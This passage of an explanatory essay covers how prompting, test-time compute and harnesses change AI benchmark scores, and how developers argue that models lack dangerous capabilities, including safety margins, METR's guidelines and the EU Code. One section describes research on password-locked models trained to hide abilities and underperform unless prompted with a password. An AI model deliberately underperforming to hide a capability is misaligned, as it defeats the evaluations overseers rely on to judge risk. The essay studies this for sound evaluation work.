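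They also illustrate how omissions could add up on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's score of 80.8%, they apply nine successive downgrades, such as removing tools or reasoning, and arrive at 9.9%. This is a poor estimate of the elicitation gap. They inferred six of the steps from other comparisons, and the three they took directly from published scores also switch to an older model. Multiplying the steps assumes they act independently, but a search prompt and thinking mode probably reinforce each other.

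### When elicitation overstates ability

Better elicitation can also make a score too high, most simply when researchers try many prompts on the test questions and report the best result. Suppose 20 prompts are equally good and each scores around 50% on 100 questions, with an independent random error of 5 points. The best of the 20 will appear, on average, about 9 points better than it really is. Real prompts are tested on the same questions, so the error is usually smaller, but a claimed gain of a few points could easily come from selection alone.

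Choosing prompts on separate questions, as the search methods in the HELM study did, prevents most of this inflation. Aali and colleagues picked the best of the four alternatives by its test score, but that inflated their results very little, since the step-by-step prompt alone gives an average gain of 5.7 points instead of 6.1. They warn that prompt optimisation could encourage developers to game leaderboards unless evaluators standardise the kinds of prompt, report how much searching went into them, or summarise scores over several prompts.

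A prompt can also contain part of the solution, as the worked search for Vertex Cover did. A conventional program could run the same kind of search, so Claude's 31% is better evidence of how reliably the model follows long procedures than of how useful it is for solving these puzzles.

Scoring several attempts against the answer key has a similar effect. On the mathematics test described earlier, GPT-OSS-120B's score would rise by ten problems if it were reported as coverage over three attempts, but a user who let the model choose among its own answers would gain only three.

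Comparisons go wrong when one model receives more help than another. If an evaluator elicits model $a$ but tests model $b$ with a direct prompt, the apparent lead is

$$E_a - D_b = (E_a - E_b) + g_b,$$

which overstates $a$'s lead by the whole of $b$'s gain. Aali and colleagues provide an example when they test Qwen3 4B on IFEval, a benchmark of following instructions. An optimised prompt raised its score from 65.4% to 78.8%, slightly above the 78.4% that HELM's leaderboard gives for DeepSeek-R1. This shows how much a prompt can change a small model's apparent standing. It does not show that Qwen3 4B follows instructions as well as DeepSeek-R1, which did not have an optimised prompt.

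The same problem arises when models use different amounts of computation. If one model writes ten solutions, the model it is compared with should get the same budget in tokens or money. Otherwise, the comparison mixes differences in model quality with differences in budget.

### When the direct score is the right one

A direct score is the right measure for some questions. Someone who asks a chatbot about a contract or a rash will rarely add worked examples or compare 20 phrasings, so a company deciding what to offer such users needs to know how the model performs on the prompts they write. HELM's developers gave a similar reason for using simple prompts. According to Aali and colleagues, the developers wanted to encourage models that work without "model-specific incantations".

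To measure ordinary use, the evaluator should keep the product's default settings as well as use plain prompts. If a chatbot reasons and searches the web by default, a test with both switched off doesn't measure what its users normally get. Users also phrase the same request differently, so averaging scores over many natural phrasings would give a better estimate than a single plain prompt. The evaluator should also report how much the scores vary.

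A direct prompt is also appropriate for testing whether a model will find a method unaided. On the trip-planning task, demonstrating a search in the prompt would spoil a test of whether Claude backtracks without being shown how. The elicited score is the relevant one when users have the time and skill to improve the set-up, as a software company might, or when a safety decision depends on what a determined user could achieve.

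A failure with a direct prompt is evidence that a model does badly with such prompts, but only weak evidence that it cannot do the task. Likewise, a success obtained through elicitation does not show that ordinary users will get the same result.

### What an evaluation should report

Gringras and Salahshoor propose a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. Its core is three facts: the exact model version, the kind of system the conclusion is about, and whether reasoning was on. They estimate that reporting these would take about two sentences. This would be a large improvement on current practice, but it isn't enough to work out the bias in a ranking. The table adds items that follow from the other studies.

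| What to report | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| Exact model version, date of the test, thinking level, tools and harness | Without these, nobody can tell which system produced the score |
| Full prompts and chat template, how many prompts the researchers tried, and which questions they used to choose among them | Readers can then check for selection on the test and for solutions supplied by hand |
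| Direct and elicited scores for every model, with equal elicitation effort | These give each model's gain and show whether the ranking depends on the prompt |
| Temperature, number of runs, average and standard deviation, with at least ten runs on small tests | Chance can otherwise reverse a ranking |
| Token and money budgets, with separate counts of truncated, unreadable and wrong answers | Failing to finish or to follow a layout differs from failing to solve the problem |
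| How the evaluator chose among several attempts | Coverage is higher than the score a user can get without the answers |
| Outputs for each question | Others can regrade the answers and test the differences between models |

Running every model under many prompts may cost too much for a large benchmark. For models that don't reason by default, the HELM results suggest at least adding one run with a request for step-by-step reasoning. For tasks that need a long search, at least one run should also include a worked example of the procedure, and evaluators should report who wrote it.

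The conclusion should state the test conditions. The abstract for the Vertex Cover experiment, for example, could report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking on, solved 2 of 100 instances from a direct prompt and 31 when the prompt included a worked search written by a person.

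## Concluding that a model lacks a dangerous capability

Developers test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or break into a computer network. If a model does badly enough, the developer can argue that it needs no special safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) calls this an inability argument. Because a low score is then a reason to release the model, any gain from prompting or test-time scaling that the test missed is a risk the developer hasn't measured. Developers also have less reason to question a low score here than on an ordinary benchmark, where a better prompt would improve the model's ranking.

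Confidence intervals don't solve this problem, because they account for sampling error but not for prompts the evaluator never tried. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 2% on Vertex Cover with a direct prompt (95% interval about 0.2% to 7%), but it reached 31% with a worked search.

Academic papers are a weak basis for inability arguments, partly because many test outdated models. Gringras and Salahshoor found that the gap between the models tested in papers and the best available ones was growing by about four points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

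### A threshold with a fixed margin

Evaluators can allow for imperfect elicitation by adding a safety margin to a model's score. Suppose a developer considers a model dangerous if it could complete 50% of a set of hacking tasks with the best available elicitation. Last year's model completed 20% of them with a direct prompt and 30% after thorough elicitation. The developer therefore adds 10 percentage points to each new model's direct-prompt score and restricts the model if the total reaches 50%.

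| This year's model | Direct score | Score plus margin | Decision | Score with full elicitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain has grown to 20 points | 38% | 48% | Release | 58% |
| Gain is still 10 points | 38% | 48% | Release | 48% |
| Gain has shrunk to 4 points | 42% | 52% | Restrict | 46% |

If gains grow with capability, the developer releases a dangerous model. If they shrink, it restricts a model that is below the threshold.

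Even a "fixed" margin depends on the scale used to express it. Last year's rise from 20% to 30% can be expressed as a gain of 10 points, an increase of 0.54 in log odds, or a ratio of 1.5. Applied to this year's direct score of 38%, those margins give 48%, 51% and 57%. The developer would release the model under the first margin and restrict it under the other two.

In March 2024, the evaluation organisation METR tried to estimate how large such a margin should be by running agents on 195 tasks, including programming, web research and system administration (METR, 2024). OpenAI's post-training had raised the success rate of a simple GPT-4 agent from 5% to 30%, about as much as METR's best agent gained when METR switched it from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4. METR then added better tools and prompts, and had the agent generate eight possible actions at each step. A second model, trained on 8,947 human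 ratings, chose among them. Together, these additions raised the success rate only from 30% to 38%, and the increase was not statistically significant.

These results suggested that a modest margin might be enough for a model with competent post-training, although METR expected "substantial headroom to remain". METR's agents had also stopped improving by 500,000 tokens per task. By 2026, newer agents in AISI's security tests were still improving at 50 million tokens, and a different harness raised GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 by at least 36 points. The tasks differ too much to establish a trend, but a developer that reused an 8-point margin from GPT-4 would have badly underestimated what Astra could score on ARC-AGI-3.

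### Models trained to hide an ability

An evaluator normally can't tell how much ability a test has missed, because nobody knows the model's true ability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by hiding abilities on purpose. They trained each model to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it did not. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password.

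They say that a model "exhibits" a capability if it gives good answers with a particular kind of prompt, and "possesses" it if some reasonable prompt would bring out those answers. A reasonable prompt must not supply the capability itself. Asking a model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, for example, but giving it a French–English dictionary is not. A prompt with a worked search is borderline by this standard, because it supplies the algorithm but leaves the model to carry it out.

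The main experiments used models with about 7 billion parameters on programming, competition mathematics, finding faults in code, and the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. The results depended on what the evaluator had to work with:

| What the evaluator has | How much of the hidden ability returned |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts without the password | Little or none, by design |
| Good solutions to use for fine-tuning | Nearly all, except on finding faults in code. One solution was often enough to recover most of it on tasks with long answers, while MMLU took a few hundred |
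| Solutions from a weaker model, Llama 7B | Part of it. The model did better than Llama 7B but often far worse than it did with the password |
| A way to grade answers, but no good solutions | Most of it on the two code tasks, if the model's visible answers were good enough to start from. Much less on mathematics |

Fine-tuning on one kind of problem usually restored performance on the others, even when each kind had its own password. Fine-tuning on a subject outside the locked set did not restore performance well.

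A model can therefore score low with ordinary prompting even when training on a single example would largely restore the ability. On MMLU, the locked model had learned to answer badly even though its prompt included a correctly answered question. But the experiment can't show how much a better prompt would recover, or that prompting always fails where fine-tuning succeeds. Greenblatt and colleagues call their models a poor fit for testing prompting methods because they made no special effort to make the locks resist such methods.

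These experiments also suggest why elicitation could become harder as models improve. Fine-tuning works best with demonstrations as good as the hidden ability. Once a model is more capable than the people who write the demonstrations, training on their solutions may recover only part of its ability, as training on Llama 7B's did. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* adds that a model might do best with strategies unlike any human's, and calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question".

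Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, but it does need some correct answers to reinforce. There were few in the mathematics experiment, because the locked model imitated Pythia-1B, which is very bad at mathematics. An ability would therefore be hardest to detect if it exceeded human skill and almost never appeared without the right prompt.

Real hidden abilities could be harder to find than the ones in this experiment. Greenblatt and colleagues had specially trained their models to do well on each task, which may have made the skill easier to recover. In a small test with 18-million-parameter models, the researchers built in the lock from the start of training instead of adding it afterwards. Unlocking those models took two to four times as much data, although the total was still small.

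### What evaluators and regulators ask for

METR's elicitation guidelines, also from March 2024, ask evaluators to work out why a model failed before they count the failure. METR (2024) distinguishes three kinds:

- Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. Examples are a program that cuts off the instructions, a refusal, or an agent that submits its answer unchecked with plenty of budget left. Evaluators should repair these and rerun the task, or count it as a success.
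- Real failures have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea. Evaluators should try to reduce them on practice tasks, then accept those that remain in the final test.
- Trade-offs have a fix that helps on some tasks and hurts on others. An agent that checks every step may make fewer mistakes but run out of tokens.

Many of MiniMax M2.5's failures on the simulated app workflows would probably count as spurious under METR's rules, because the model often gave no valid plan or choice.

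Evaluators finish by declaring that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that their safety margin is sufficient. METR recommends checking these declarations later by having another team try to beat the score. It also suggests running the whole procedure on a password-locked model to see whether the procedure reveals the hidden ability. METR had not yet carried out a full evaluation with the guidelines when it published them, and it described them as informed guesses.

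In a companion protocol, METR (2024) says evaluators should adjust the measured score for "additional scaling, elicitation or other factors" before comparing it with a danger threshold. METR gives no formula for the adjustment and leaves to future work how scores grow with elicitation effort. The protocol does scale the token budget with the task, allowing at least twice the cost of human labour on it.

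Developers of the most advanced models can voluntarily follow the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to comply with the AI Act. Its text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, commits them to using state-of-the-art methods that "minimise the risk of under-elicitation". They must put at least as much effort into elicitation as people who might misuse the model, and test it under conditions that match its expected use. They must also apply a safety margin that accounts for several uncertainties, including "under-elicitation of model evaluations" and the accuracy of similar past assessments.

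The margin clause does not specify the margin's size or tie it to the model's capability. A developer could still use the wording about past accuracy to justify a larger margin if earlier tests had increasingly underestimated its models. The elicitation clause lists "adapting test-time compute" as one possible technique but does not require scores at several compute budgets.

The Code also lets a developer treat a new model as similarly safe to an approved one, which removes the need for an independent evaluation of that risk. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the approved one on lightweight benchmarks of general and risk-related ability. This is risky if models with equal scores gain differently from elicitation, as GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-Thinking did on the 8-puzzle. The Code partly guards against this by requiring the benchmarks to meet its general evaluation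 standard and requiring "a sufficiently wide safety margin", but it again does not specify how wide.

### What the companies have reported

Companies' own policies also endorse thorough elicitation. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that the policies it compared include evaluations "designed to elicit the full capabilities of the model". But Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* compared eight models in November 2025 and found that developers had described their elicitation methods for only three.

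| Model | Extra computation | Other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Flexible token limits in security tests; extended thinking and, on one virology test, five attempts | Tools, harnesses, prompts revised after failures, and a version of the model that does not refuse harmful requests |
| GPT-5 | Twelve attempts at security challenges; several runs on AI research tasks | Tools in security tests; harnesses, prompts and special post-training, without saying in which tests |
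| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10 to 50 attempts in security tests; 50 retries in tests of deception; runs of two lengths on AI research tasks | Tools, harnesses and prompt engineering |

The entry for Llama 4, Grok-4, DeepSeek R1, GLM-4.6 and Qwen3-Max is "Not Mentioned". Their developers may have done more than they published, but outsiders can't rely on an inability argument without knowing how hard anyone tried to elicit the capability.

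The number of attempts can determine whether a model appears dangerous. If each independent attempt at a security challenge has a 5% chance of success, coverage (the chance that at least one attempt succeeds) is 40% with 10 attempts and 92% with 50. Coverage is a reasonable measure here because an attacker can usually see whether a break-in worked. It is less suitable for written answers about virology, because a novice might not recognise the correct one.

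Gemini's runs of two lengths come closest to a test at several budgets. It had either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours. Both sets total about 32 hours, so they seem to compare ways of dividing the same budget. That could show whether longer runs work better than more runs, but not whether a larger total budget would reveal more ability. None of the methods listed for the three models is a safety margin, let alone one that changes with capability.

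The companies' written frameworks leave much of this unspecified. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 of them on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. Stelling and colleagues argue that thresholds should include safety margins, because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. A margin means little without a measurable threshold, but every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often relying on words such as "severe" or "acceptable".

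The scores reflect companies' written commitments rather than what they do, and low scores may be natural in such a young field. The wording still matters, because California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own framework, and a vague commitment is harder to violate.

### How much elicitation is enough

Developers can reasonably reply that full elicitation is expensive and has no natural end. METR designed its protocol for a small team with a few million dollars and about a month, and under the EU Code, 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations. No fixed period can rule out the later discovery of a better method. METR acknowledges that if another team tried 100 strategies, one might produce a large gain within a week, so it asks evaluators to vouch only that no known method would predictably do so.

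Elicitation can also go beyond what real users could achieve, since few of them could build a specialised harness or train a model to rate its actions. METR warns that its method may overestimate a model's capabilities if evaluators wrongly classify real failures as spurious. Too large a margin can also delay a useful model or lead a developer to pay for safeguards it doesn't need.

How much this objection matters depends on who can get the model and what they can do with it. If the weights are public or stolen, an attacker can fine-tune the model for as long as they like, so tests that use only prompts are inadequate. If users can only send prompts to a monitored service, fine-tuning may reveal abilities that those users could never reach. Even then, the average user's skill is the wrong standard, because one skilled user can publish a prompt or harness for everyone else.

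A developer can find out that last year's margin no longer fits, without trying every method, by testing each new model at a few levels of effort and seeing whether the score is still rising. Suppose the model in the earlier example scores 38% with a direct prompt, 46% after a week of elicitation and 53% after a month. The 10-point margin is then too small, and the true gap could be larger still. Scores of 38%, 41% and 41% would support a smaller margin, at least for the methods tried. The levels should differ in method as well as computation, because more of the same effort can miss a large gain. GPT-5.6 Sol was already at maximum reasoning effort on ARC-AGI-3 when a change of harness nearly tripled its score.
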